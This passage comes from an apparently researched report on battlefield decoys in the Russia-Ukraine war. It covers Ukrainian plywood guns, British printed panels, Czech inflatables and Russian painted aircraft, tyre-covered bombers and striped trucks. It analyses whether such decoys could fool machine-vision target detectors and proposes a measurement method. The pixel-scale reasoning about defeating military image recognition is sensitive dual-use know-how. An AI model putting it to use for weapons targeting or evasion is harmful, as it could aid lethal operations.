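Makers choose which weapons to copy largely according to orders from the front. Mykhailo Roman, who coordinates volunteers in the Zakarpattia region, told Ukrainska Pravda (*Destroy me quickly*, 2024) that his group built up to 200 dummy Stugna anti-tank missile launchers at the request of units it knew. The group used metal, wood and plastic drainage pipe, and cut the cost of each dummy from 3,000–4,000 hryvnias to about 1,000 (roughly $26).

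Makers disagree about how much detail a decoy needs. Metinvest's workshop has made its copies more realistic over time. At the expensive end, an unnamed Ukrainian company built a drivable copy of a HIMARS rocket launcher on a modified truck. One person involved told Ukrainska Pravda that only the sound of the gears distinguished it from a real one.

Reactive Post, a charity that supplies plywood M777s, puts more effort into the position around the gun. Its founder, Pavlo Narozhnyi, said in Mezha's *Plywood artillery* that crews bury and cover real towed guns so well that only the barrel sticks out. A decoy therefore needs a plausible piece of barrel in a plausible position. Engineers choose a place where it would make military sense to put artillery, then put up nets and scatter rubbish. Other units add wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. An officer of Ukraine's 33rd Mechanised Brigade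 told Shevchenko that a visiting commander had seen such decoys and demanded to know who had ordered the guns there.

Whether a barrel and a net would also convince a detector depends partly on range. The barrel of an M777 is about 6 metres long. The example camera in the first section, viewing it from the side, would show it about 53 pixels long and two thick at 300 metres. At 1 km it would be 16 pixels long and only half a pixel thick, so the camera would record a faint line at best. The net, the disturbed soil and the tracks leading to them would take up far more of the picture. Zhao and colleagues found that detectors use a stop sign's surroundings to recognise it, so a convincing gun position might raise a detector's confidence score for a poor copy of the gun. Nobody has published a test of this with artillery.

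The volunteer group Apate has a different reason for leaving detail out of its dummy HAWK air-defence launcher, which also differs visibly in shape from the original. dev.ua's *Ukrainian volunteers showed a mock-up of the Western HAWK air defense system* quotes the news site Militarnyi's view that the low resolution of Russian reconnaissance drones and the distance from which they film can make up for these shortcomings. This is the pixels-on-target argument, and it should hold for software as well as for a person watching a screen. But Militarnyi doesn't say at what range, or for which camera, the copy is good enough.

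Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, proposed combining decoys with different levels of detail. He told Ukrainska Pravda that to protect a new artillery system, the army might order nine dummies: three inflatable, three plywood and three highly accurate. He didn't explain how he arrived at this mix.

### What a strike tells the maker

Makers judge a decoy mainly by whether the enemy attacks it. Soldiers send the Zakarpattia volunteers videos of shelled dummies, and the army gives Metinvest the wreckage of drones that hit its decoys. By October 2023 the company had supplied 250 decoys, and the head of the workshop told the *Wall Street Journal* that about half had been hit. That count is rough, since RBC-Ukraine had already reported in September that "hundreds" had been destroyed. If a decoy stands in the enemy's view for too long without being attacked, Metinvest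 redesigns it.

This is a sensible way to run a workshop, but it can't separate the reasons why a decoy survived. The chance of a strike is roughly

*P*(strike) = *P*(seen) × *P*(believed, once seen) × *P*(attacked, once believed)

Suppose Russian forces attack every decoy they think is real, and they strike half of those deployed. They may have seen only half and been fooled by all of those, or seen 90 per cent and rejected nearly half of those as fakes. In the first case, the maker should keep the design and ask the army to put the decoys somewhere more visible. A shortage of Russian drones in the sector would also make decoys last longer, whatever they looked like.

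A strike on a decoy also doesn't show whether a person or software mistook it for a real target. Ukrainska Pravda relays a *Washington Post* report from August 2022 that Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at wooden replicas of HIMARS launchers. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes AI as nearly absent from the front that year, so people almost certainly chose those targets. Later strikes are harder to interpret because, according to Frontliner, Russia began using machine vision in 2023 to process data from its reconnaissance flights. Software may therefore have flagged some decoys as targets for the people who ordered the attacks.

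A person may still choose the target for an attack drone that has machine vision on board. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers announced serial production of one such drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025. The developers say it can strike autonomously, but only after an operator has chosen the target, so a hit on a plywood howitzer would not show that the decoy had fooled the software.

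In Shevchenko's report, Narozhnyi says that Reactive Post's best-known decoy, an M777 called Tolya, survived hits by at least 14 Lancet attack drones; in Mezha's, he says 16. Troops repaired it with tape and screws after each hit and put it back. The decoy cost $500–600, while 14 Lancets at about $35,000 each cost Russia nearly half a million dollars. Even allowing for some exaggeration, the strikes are strong evidence that a plain plywood copy in a good position can deceive whoever selects targets for Lancets, but they don't show how a detector would have scored it.

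A decoy can be useful even if it is never attacked. Viktor Talanov, who designs inflatable decoys, argues that a drone operator who suspects a fake still loses time deciding, as Litnarovych reports in *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*. But a person involved in making decoys warned Ukrainska Pravda that careless use can lead the enemy to scout more thoroughly instead of firing at whatever they see. The same person cited unnamed experts who believe that proper use of decoys cuts equipment losses by 30 to 50 per cent, though no study accompanies that estimate.

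### Has anyone in Ukraine run a decoy through a detector?

No Ukrainian maker, unit or institute appears to have published a detector's score for a decoy in use at the front, in Ukrainian or English. The public material consists of a stated aim, some unsupported claims of success, and tests of other things.

Tsybulia and Volokyta have this aim, and there are signs that others share it. A conference at the Zhytomyr Military Institute in October 2025 included a paper by R. I. Hladych on using AI against AI to counter enemy reconnaissance.

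A post on novikov.ua, taken from a Telegram channel, goes much further and claims success in the field. It says that inflatable decoys from an American company are deceiving the Russian AI that detects, classifies and prioritises targets, but it doesn't identify the AI or claim that anyone tested the decoys against it. It cites unnamed military sources for the strikes on the decoys. Even if those strikes took place, they would not show that software had mistaken the decoys for real targets.

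Ukrainian researchers have published scores for detectors on real equipment. Bychkov and colleagues, for example, compared three detector designs on the same images. At Lviv Polytechnic, Yunak, Klymash and Demydov used neural networks to generate and recognise camouflage nets, which hide equipment rather than imitate it, in *Generation and Recognition of Fractal Camouflage Structures* (2024). The defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, have run large trials of drones that home in on moving ground targets. The trials were mainly meant to help choose products to buy, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense and Brave1 conducted large-scale tests of UAVs*.

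Someone may have run the tests without publishing the scores. Ukraine's General Staff told Ukrainska Pravda that the use of decoys was not a subject for public discussion, and Metinvest had by then stopped talking about its own. Tsybulia and Volokyta note that official Ukrainian lists of restricted information cover research on countering enemy targeting and on making objects harder to detect. A successful test would probably fall under those rules. An army would also be foolish to publish which of its decoys a common detector mistakes for the real thing, since the enemy could use the result to retrain its own detector.

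A basic test would be easy because Ukraine already runs detectors on a large scale. Karpus's *Avengers AI helps the Ukrainian military identify enemy vehicles* describes a defence ministry platform that finds more than 12,000 targets a week in video from drones and cameras. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* gives a detection time of 2.2 seconds for Russian hardware. Someone with access to such a system could run footage of a decoy through it in an afternoon.

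The detector's results would need careful interpretation because developers built these systems to find Russian equipment. A dummy D-20 would be a fair test, since both armies use the real gun. A dummy M777 might score badly only because the detector's training data included no M777s. To test decoys of Western weapons, the testers would first have to retrain the detector on pictures of the real weapons, which the Ukrainian army can easily take.

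### What a sound test would measure

The simplest useful test would film a decoy and the real weapon from the same drone, on the same day and at the same distances and angles, and run both films through several detectors. Without the real weapon for comparison, a decoy that a detector reports in 30 per cent of passes at 1 km could be wrongly judged a failure, even if the detector reports the real gun in only 35 per cent.

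Because Ukrainian decoys usually sit in a prepared position, the test also needs a third film, of the same nets, ruts and crates with no gun at all. Let *D* be the share of passes in which the detector reports the real gun, *F* the share in which it reports the decoy, and *B* the share in which it reports a gun in the empty position. Then

*R* = (*F* − *B*) / (*D* − *B*)

measures how much of the real gun's effect the copy reproduces. A value of 1 means the detector responds to the copy as often as to the original, and 0 means the copy adds nothing to the position. The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

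| | Real gun (*D*) | Decoy (*F*) | Empty position (*B*) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1, 300 m | 90% | 72% | 5% | 0.79 |
| Detector 1, 1 km | 40% | 36% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Detector 2, 300 m | 85% | 20% | 5% | 0.19 |

At 300 metres, the decoy works well on one detector and badly on the other, so a maker who had tried only Detector 1 would be far too confident in it. At 1 km, the decoy scores almost as high as the real gun, but the nets and ruts cause most of the false alarms. An army that expected to face this detector only at long range could set up empty positions without building decoy guns. When *D* and *B* are nearly equal, small errors change *R* a lot, so the testers should always publish the three rates beside it.

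The number of passes matters more than the number of frames, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. With 20 separate passes over each object, a 20-point gap between 90 per cent for the real gun and 70 per cent for the decoy has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it could be due to chance. With 100 passes, the margin falls to about 11 points. The passes should also cover different weather and seasons. *A cascade method for improving object detection systems* (Yudina and Degtyar, 2026) reports that the precision and recall of YOLO models both fall markedly when weather, light or scale changes. These changes may affect the decoy more than the real gun, since wet plywood doesn't look like wet steel.

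Nobody outside the Russian forces knows what threshold a Russian detector uses, so the testers should repeat the calculation at several thresholds. They should also include at least one network small enough to fit on a drone and one large model like those an analyst might use on the ground. If a decoy has a tuned surface, they should also compare it with an untuned copy, as described in the first section.

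A further round of testing would show how long a design is likely to keep working. The testers would retrain each detector on a few dozen labelled pictures of the decoy, then measure *D* and *F* again on new film. If *F* falls sharply while *D* stays the same, the decoy has some feature that distinguishes it from a real gun, and the enemy could learn it from a few captured decoys. The decoy is a good copy if the detector can reject it only by missing real guns too.

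The same set-up could measure *F* at each distance for Kamyshin's three grades of decoy: inflatable, plywood and highly accurate copies. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic threat recognition create a need for "good enough" decoys of medium fidelity. That may well be right, but putting a number on "good enough" requires these measurements. If all three grades score the same beyond 500 metres, the army can keep the expensive copies for places that drones inspect from close by.

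No laboratory test can include the enemy's actual detector or the people who check its reports. Metinvest already judges a design by how long it stands, and the army could build on this by randomly assigning two versions of a decoy to similar positions and recording the time until the first attack on each. Differences in visibility and drone supply would then tend to even out between the versions. The result would show which version to build, but not whether a person or a program had been deceived, because it would apply to the whole Russian targeting process.

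## British, Czech and other Western decoys built for drone cameras

Two foreign suppliers of decoys to Ukraine have taken opposite approaches. A team in Britain's Ministry of Defence prints photographs of real weapons on panels that troops assemble on arrival. The Czech company Inflatech makes full-size inflatable vehicles out of fabric. The British design copies a vehicle's surface closely but simplifies its shape. An inflatable has the vehicle's full volume, but its edges are rounded and it has less fine detail.

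### Photographs on flat-packed panels

The British team, Taskforce Kindred, handles Ukrainian requests for equipment and designs its decoys with private companies. *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians* (Kostina, 2025), citing *The Times*, reports that the team takes digital photographs of a real weapon, prints them on material and sends the parts to Ukraine. It has copied the Challenger 2 tank and the AS-90 self-propelled gun, both in limited supply. Euromaidan Press, citing the same *Times* article, reports that the team has 20 people and that troops can assemble a decoy within hours.

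According to RBC-Ukraine, Lowri Simner, a Royal Air Force officer, said Britain had to adapt by using photographs because Russian forces now have satellite images and drones and have become better at spotting inflatables.

Accounts differ on how many decoys Britain sends. Kostina gives up to 30 for every five real vehicles, as does Militarnyi's *UK sends Flat-Packed Decoys to Ukraine to Confuse Russia About Arms Supplies*, which attributes the figure to Colonel Oliver Todd, the taskforce's head of procurement. Euromaidan Press gives up to 30 for each real vehicle. The lower ratio, six decoys per vehicle, is better supported, and even that would make a detector's reports unreliable. If the detector reported every vehicle and every decoy, five reports in 35 would be correct, a precision of 14 per cent. With 30 decoys per vehicle, precision would be about 3 per cent.

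According to Kostina, the copies are hard to tell from real equipment at about 25 metres. This appears to be the makers' own estimate, given without details of who looked, from which side or with what camera. If it is right for a person with normal eyesight, the print has more than enough detail for a drone camera. A sharp eye can separate points about 7 millimetres apart at 25 metres, while a pixel of the example camera in the first section covers about 1 centimetre at that distance and 11 centimetres at 300 metres.

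The photographs give a detector more than texture. They also contain the shapes inside the outline, such as wheels, hatches and the dark gap under the hull. Shuvo and Hossain's flat pictures of cars fooled four detectors at close range, but they looked right only to an approaching driver. A printed panel has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a storage box sticks out from a tank's side by a depth *h*, and the decoy shows it as a flat picture. To a camera at an angle *φ* from straight on, the printed box appears out of place by

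*h* sin *φ*

For a box half a metre deep seen at 45 degrees, the error is 35 centimetres, which is about three pixels at 300 metres and one pixel at 1 km. A drone circling nearby could therefore detect the flatness, but one passing at a distance probably could not.

A photograph also fixes the direction of the light. If the sun was to the tank's left when the team photographed it, the printed shadows stay on the right all day, while the decoy's own shadow moves across the ground. An attentive analyst might notice the mismatch, but its effect on a detector is unknown.

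The British Army has also tried a plainer design. DefenseMirror's *UK Trailing Decoy Armored Vehicles to Fool Russian Lancet Drones* (2024) describes a sheet-metal copy of the Stormer, an armoured vehicle that carries anti-aircraft missiles. The decoy takes two hours to assemble. According to the report, a person close by can easily tell it is fake, but it could fool the imaging systems of drones overhead. The report gives no trial results. Sheet metal can reproduce flat armour plates and sharp corners, so this decoy should keep its outline from more directions than a printed picture of one side.

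### An inflatable Leopard

Inflatech showed an inflatable Leopard 2A4 tank at an arms fair in Brno in May 2023. The defence publisher Janes reported that the company was supplying this model to Ukraine (Fiorenza, 2023). The decoy weighs 44 kilograms, and two people can inflate it in ten minutes with a small petrol or diesel engine. Inflatech says it stays stable in winds of up to 15 metres per second.

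The decoy's hull and turret have real depth, so its outline changes roughly as it should when a drone flies round it, and its shadow on the ground is also about right. Air pressure rounds the corners, but this alters the outline very little. A right-angled corner rounded to a radius *r* falls short of the true corner by at most (√2 − 1)*r*, or 0.41*r*. With a radius of 20 centimetres, that is 8 centimetres, less than one pixel at 300 metres. The rounding affects the shading more. Brightness jumps where two plates meet on a steel tank, but on the inflatable it changes gradually across the curve, which is about two pixels wide at 300 metres.

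Laboratory experiments don't show which design is more likely to fool a detector. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, an ordinary classifier lost far more accuracy when they cut up an object's parts than when they smoothed away its texture. The printed photographs contain correctly shaped parts as well as texture, so this result doesn't clearly favour the inflatable. A maker could also combine the two methods by printing wheels and windows on an inflatable.

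Drone operators can spot a fake tank fairly easily by its lack of detail, flat elements and air pumps, according to Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*. Flatness would also make Kindred's panels easier to spot. Inflatables still draw attacks, though. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a video, released by Russia, of a drone homing in on an inflatable M270 rocket launcher. Viktor Talanov designed the decoy and has also made copies of Soviet equipment for the British and US armies. The video doesn't show whether software helped choose the target.

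### Comparing 0.2 metres with a pixel

Inflatech says its Leopard decoy has an "optical granularity" of 0.2 metres, a thermal granularity of 0.6 metres and an electronic granularity of 4 metres. Only the optical figure matters for an ordinary video camera. Janes reported this figure without defining it, but it presumably means the size of the smallest visible detail the decoy reproduces.

A camera records finer detail than the decoy has once each pixel covers less ground than the decoy's smallest detail. For the example camera and a 0.2-metre detail, this happens within about 530 metres. The table gives the sizes at several distances, including the sizes that result if the detector's software shrinks the whole frame to 640 pixels.

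| Distance | Ground covered by one pixel | Width of a 0.2 m detail | Width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1 cm | 21 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 300 m | 11 cm | 1.8 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 500 m | 19 cm | 1.1 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 1 km | 38 cm | 0.5 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
| 1.5 km | 57 cm | 0.4 pixels | 0.1 pixels |

At 1 km, any detail the inflatable lacks would be at most about half a pixel wide in the video, so neither a person nor a program is likely to reject it for missing detail. At 300 metres, the camera can record features between 11 and 20 centimetres across, roughly the size of a headlight or a track link. A real tank has many of these, and a pilot watching the full-resolution video might notice that the decoy lacks them. A detector working on the shrunken frame would not, because each of its pixels covers 34 centimetres. The inflatable could therefore fool the software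 at a range where it would not fool the pilot, unless the developer cuts the frame into tiles instead of shrinking it.

The comparison doesn't predict a confidence score, since a detector may miss even a real tank at 1 km. Granularity also doesn't measure colour, gloss or proportions. A turret half a metre too far forward would be more than four pixels out of place at 300 metres, however fine its detail. The distances depend on the lens. With a 10-degree view, each of the same camera's pixels covers 9 centimetres at 1 km, so it would show about as much detail on the decoy as the wider lens does from 240 metres.

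Inflatech also claims that the decoy looks real to an RQ-20, a small American reconnaissance drone, from about 1,500 metres. This is a sales claim, and Fiorenza doesn't report the zoom setting or whether a person or a program judged the image. On a 1,920-pixel camera, the missing detail would begin to show at that range only if the field of view were narrower than about 15 degrees. The claim is therefore plausible for a wide view, where a decoy needs less detail to look real.

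### What Western armies ask a decoy to deceive

Project APATE, a British Army competition, is the closest thing to a public requirement for decoys that deceive machine vision. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds defence research, ran the competition, which is unrelated to the Ukrainian volunteer group Apate. DASA's *Competition Document* (2024) lists human scouts and sensors that use artificial intelligence and machine learning as threats that identify targets. A decoy has to deceive visual, infrared and acoustic sensors, including those on aircraft, at 500 metres by day or 200 metres at night.

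At 500 metres, each pixel of the example camera covers 19 centimetres, almost exactly Inflatech's optical figure. On visible detail alone, Inflatech's Leopard would just about meet the daytime requirement. But APATE excluded inflatables, and DASA's *Contemporary Deception for the British Army* (2024), a set of answers for bidders, also required physical decoys to be genuinely different from those already on the market. The army also preferred decoys that two people could assemble in under 30 minutes, whereas the Stormer takes two hours.

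The requirement sets a distance but doesn't specify a detector or a score. It lists ten cues from camouflage training as guidance for designers, including shape, shadow, shine, tracks, sound and smell. Soldiers learn such lists to avoid being noticed by people. A neural network may use some of the same cues, but a designer can't assume it gives them the same weight.

DASA offered £900,000 for six to eight projects lasting up to five months, with validation due by the end of March 2025. The trials could include a range of representative sensors. No results appear to be public, so it is unclear whether any team tested a decoy against a trained detector.

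Britain is also funding systems that detect and counter deception. DASA's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025) offers up to £1 million for them, with demonstrations due by the end of 2027. It states that current sensor-management algorithms, built largely for benign conditions, are not fit for targets that hide or misrepresent themselves. The new systems could select sensors or move them to take another look. A second view from a steep side angle could be a greater threat to a printed decoy than a better detector, because the decoy looks flat from there.

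In the United States, much of the recent work concerns radio and radar. *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (Knight, 2024) describes a trend towards electromagnetic decoys and mentions no test against automated image recognition, although it was limited to four hours of research. It does include a visual decoy, a portable copy of the Bradley fighting vehicle that the army's 3rd Infantry Division worked on with students at Georgia Tech's research institute in January 2023. The copy would be made from hardware-shop materials, and one infantry squad would be able to carry it and set it up. The teams divided the problem into appearance, heat and radio signals.

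The U.S. Army's *Inflatable Target Decoy* (2025), a purchasing notice from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, is more specific about appearance. It calls for three full-size inflatables with artwork showing headlights, windows and wheels, plus heaters and radar enhancers. The listed criteria cover size, weather resistance and a set-up time of 30 minutes, but not a recognition rate. The Army wanted copies of foreign weapons, including the Pantsir-S1 and Tunguska air-defence vehicles, for testing.

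China may use dummies in a similar way. Satellite images have shown mock-ups of American warships on missile ranges in western China, and a 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article suggests they may be used to test detection and classification algorithms. But if developers train a detector on pictures of inflatable air-defence vehicles labelled as real ones, it learns to report inflatables as targets, and an enemy with similar decoys could exploit this.

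An older US Navy project did specify neural networks, but for camouflage. Daigle (2018), in *U.S. Navy contracts for portable camouflaging technology for vehicles*, reports a contract for a kit called CLOAK, whose developers were to train two classifiers on military and commercial vehicles and design the camouflage to defeat them. A decoy project could use the same method to design decoys that the classifiers recognise as vehicles. The Naval Institute's article likewise proposes using paint and removable structures to prevent ships from being recognised, and testing them on best-guess models of the enemy's software, but it reports no trial.

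The French procurement agency, the DGA, has more general requirements. In *Fiche projet FS51* (2025), it seeks a prototype or an existing product that can represent heavy equipment or soldiers. A vehicle must be able to carry the heavy decoys, and any electromagnetic emission must be harmless to troops on foot more than 400 metres away.

An article in the Australian military journal The Forge argues that sensing systems that rely on AI can be deceived and that little has been written about their weaknesses. iTnews' *Defence trials AI radiocomms deception technology* describes a recent Australian Army trial of a system that generates fake radio traffic.

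Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of land-force commanders, warns European armies that image recognition is getting better at telling decoys from real equipment by faults in texture, shadow and geometry. Robitaille cites articles for this but gives no measured detection rate. The paper also mentions German spending of €50 million on infrared decoys and Estonian plans to buy decoys. In its only trial with a stated range, at a NATO exercise in 1987, a decoy misled a helicopter pilot, not an image-recognition system, at 200 metres.

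### Sales claims without scores

None of the printed, metal or inflatable decoys described here has a published score from a named detector. Their makers describe them in terms that could apply to deceiving software, people or both. Mönch's *Inflatable Decoys Featuring Thermal, IR and Radar Signatures*, a 2019 trade fair report, describes Milgroup's inflatable Abrams tank as aimed at "fooling hostile recognition systems" but doesn't name any. Inflatech advertises accurate life-size geometry and says its decoys influence every stage of an enemy's targeting process. In Czech Leaders' *It’s still just like a toy*, its chief executive, Vojtěch Fresser, gave the more modest example of exercises in which pilots have to identify objects on the ground through optical, thermal and radar sensors.

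Édouard Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate tactical signatures. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), he recommends aiming deception at automated classifiers as well as commanders, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

Maurin also expects a decoy to work best when the enemy first meets it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake. Like a batch of identically optimised decoys, Kindred's could be vulnerable to this because copies printed from one set of photographs all carry the same mud, scratches and shadows. At 1 km most of those marks would be too small to record, but larger printed shadows could still give the decoys away. The team could make retraining harder by photographing several tanks in different light and mixing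 the prints. APATE's requirements include a similar precaution that decoys should keep their advantage even if one is lost to the enemy.

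## Russian painted aircraft, striped trucks and mannequins aimed at machine vision

Russian forces have improvised decoys and camouflage from paint, old tyres and mannequins. The decoys have the features that a recogniser expects on a target and are meant to cause false alarms. Since 2023 Russian crews have painted outlines of aircraft on the concrete of air bases, and pictures that emerged in November 2026 show mannequins posed beside roads as anti-drone gunners. The camouflage breaks up the expected features on real equipment and is meant to cause misses. Russian forces have put tyres on the wings of bombers and, from mid-2026, bold stripes on trucks.

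The idea that these measures are meant to deceive machine vision comes mostly from journalists, bloggers and outside experts. It is more plausible for some of the measures than for others.

### Aircraft painted on concrete

A satellite image from 29 September 2023 shows the outline of a Tu-95MS bomber painted on a parking stand at Engels air base in southern Russia, including the black area round the cockpit. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* (2023) considers three possible audiences for the decoy. Analysts choosing targets from satellite images are the most likely, although good commercial images easily show the difference between the painting and a real aircraft, and radar satellites would reveal that the decoy has no height. Pilots of small drones attacking at night are less likely. The third possibility is the infrared seeker of a cruise missile,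 which compares its camera image with a library of stored images. This matching does not have to use a neural network, so a trick that works on a seeker might fail on a trained detector.

The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) lists painted fighters at Mozdok, Belbek, Gvardeyskoye and Krymsk, and states that their purpose is always to deceive drones that use basic cameras to recognise aircraft shapes. It gives no source for this claim. It adds that the tactic has probably prevented some attacks, but doesn't name one.

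A flat outline has the right shape only from directly overhead. Suppose a drone approaches a Tu-95 from the front and looks down at an angle *α*. From the nose to the top of the tail fin, the bomber spans roughly

*L* sin *α* + *h* cos *α*

in the drone's view, where *L* is its length, about 46 metres, and *h* is the height of the fin, about 12 metres. A painted copy spans only *L* sin *α*. From overhead both come to 46 metres. At 45 degrees the real bomber spans 41 metres and the copy 33, and at 15 degrees it is 24 metres against 12. Distance hides this less well than it hides the flatness of a printed tank, because a bomber is so large. Its 50-metre wingspan would cover about 130 pixels at 1 km on the example camera in the first section. A painted bomber might therefore deceive a weapon that dives steeply, but probably not a drone that comes in low.

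A painted aircraft casts no shadow, which can expose it even in images taken from above. In October 2023 the open-source analyst MT Anderson identified four MiG-31 interceptors at Belbek as paintings because they had no shadows, according to Meduza's *Satellite images of Russian airfield in annexed Crimea show fighter jets painted* (2023). A real MiG-31 is about 6 metres tall and casts a shadow some 9 metres long at noon in Crimea in late October. That shadow spans 18 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels, but only three in one with 3-metre pixels, where an analyst or a detector could easily overlook it. Discarded aircraft do cast shadows, and The War Zone's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers* notes that Russia has also used these as decoys.

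The finished outline at Engels had tyres across its middle, like the real bomber parked next to it, which suggests that it may not have been aimed at machine vision. If the painters believed that tyres stop software from recognising a bomber, putting them on a decoy would make the software less likely to mistake it for one. The tyres make more sense as a realistic detail aimed at a person, or at a seeker whose library already includes bombers with tyres on them.

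British military intelligence found painted fighters at Kirovskoe in Crimea and at least 12 other Russian bases, according to The Washington Times (2024). British intelligence thought Russian helicopters ruined the deception by regularly landing on the paintings. One image shows a Ka-52 attack helicopter on top of a painted Su-30. This would alert an analyst who compares images from different days, but a detector that examines one frame at a time might still classify the painting as a jet whenever no helicopter covered it.

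Nobody has documented a weapon that hit a painted aircraft by mistake. Andriy Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, said satellites had recorded the painting in progress, Kyiv Post reported. Since the outlines can't move, Ukraine can mark their positions on a map and set its software to ignore anything it finds there, without needing a better detector.

### Mannequins posing as gunners

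The mannequins imitate mobile fire teams, small groups of soldiers who shoot at drones. Russia deployed such teams along its supply routes after Ukrainian drones began hitting trucks and fuel tankers far behind the front in spring 2026. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes footage of roadside positions with dummies in military gear. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that published the footage, called the decoys "likely an attempt" to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

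The Russian channel that shared pictures of the dummies said only that they were there to distract Ukrainian kamikaze drones, in a caption quoted in DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026). DonPress, a Ukrainian outlet, adds that the drones probably use machine vision trained on the silhouettes of fire teams. It also suggests two motives unrelated to software: Russia is short of soldiers to man real positions, and local commanders may be sending the pictures to their superiors as proof that the road is protected.

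Russian troops had used mannequins against human pilots before. 112.ua's *Russians on the front line set up mannequins*, citing *The Telegraph*, describes realistic mannequins, some with weapons, meant to draw wasted attacks from FPV drones. In September 2026 Lenta.ru relayed an army newspaper's interview with a Russian battalion chief of staff, who said his men had entered the town of Kostiantynivka with mannequins in camouflage and that the trick had helped the advance. His is the only claim that any of the mannequins worked, and it comes from the side that used them. He was describing an infantry assault, and nothing in the report suggests that software was the target.

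The roadside scenes contain the features a detector might look for. According to DonPress, the Russians used old broken-down cars, dummies in uniform and machine guns pointing at the sky. On the example camera at 300 metres, a standing figure would be about 16 pixels tall and a car about 40 pixels long, but a machine-gun barrel would be less than half a pixel thick. At 1 km, the figure would shrink to five pixels and the car to 12. The parked car would then be almost the only feature a detector could use, and the detector would classify it as a target only if its developers had trained it to look for cars or for scenes of this kind.

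There are no reports on whether a Ukrainian drone has attacked one of the dummy teams. Ukrainian drone units struck real teams in May, so a convincing copy could plausibly draw a strike. It could also lead a pilot to choose another road, which would protect the traffic just as well without leaving any wreckage to count.

### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS at Engels with its wings and the top of its fuselage covered in tyres. Pictures of a Tu-160 bomber and a Su-34 strike aircraft with tyres on top of them followed within weeks. The Aviationist lists several explanations that circulated at the time. The tyres might shield the aircraft from small explosive drones or make it harder to target by radar, or the bombers might have been retired airframes serving as decoys.

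The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres broke up the aircraft's infrared signature to confuse missiles that recognise targets by matching images. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Ukraine already had Storm Shadow missiles with imaging infrared seekers and, at around the same time, began using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar seeker. The site also said that nobody knew how well the tyres worked.

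Most later reports rely on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion on 13 September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she was explaining why soldiers need to be able to retrain image-recognition models themselves. Her "classic unclassified example" was software used to detect a plane from above. If someone puts tyres on the wings, she said, many models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She didn't mention Russia at that point, say which models had failed or give a failure rate.

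Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres can disrupt recognition, because she worked with vision models, but it is not evidence of Russian intentions. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) nevertheless presented it as confirmation by the US military of what Russia was trying to do. Moore was also talking about trained vision models, whereas the site's theory concerned missile seekers.

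Her claim is plausible for other reasons. Tyres barely change an aircraft's outline but change the surface of its wings, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks depend on texture more in aerial images than in ordinary photographs. A car tyre is about 60 centimetres across, so it would be only one to two pixels wide at 1 km on the example camera, but rows of tyres would still show up as dark blotches on a pale wing.

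The best-known attack on aircraft with tyres on them was Operation Spider's Web on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) describes video of drones closing in on bombers, many of which had tyres on their wings. Other drones landed on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance aircraft, one covered in tyres and the other in what looked like sandbags.

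The tyres didn't stop the attack, but the attack was a poor test of whether tyres confuse software. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that operators flew the drones by live video over Russian mobile phone networks, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. CSIS thinks machine vision probably helped the operators aim at weak points. The software was probably trained on images of Soviet aircraft in Ukrainian museums, which presumably had no tyres on their wings.

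Some of the drones may have provided a better test of the tyres. Janes quotes a statement by the SBU, Ukraine's security service, that several lost their signal and continued under artificial intelligence along a planned route until they reached a designated target. The SBU didn't specify in that statement what those drones hit, and a drone can follow a planned route to a parked aircraft without recognising it. It is therefore unclear whether any of them picked out a tyre-covered bomber by its appearance, which would mean the tyres had failed against at least one model.

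### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared online of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks covered in high-contrast stripes. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both covered nearly the whole truck, including the wheels and tyres. The patterns resemble the dazzle paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

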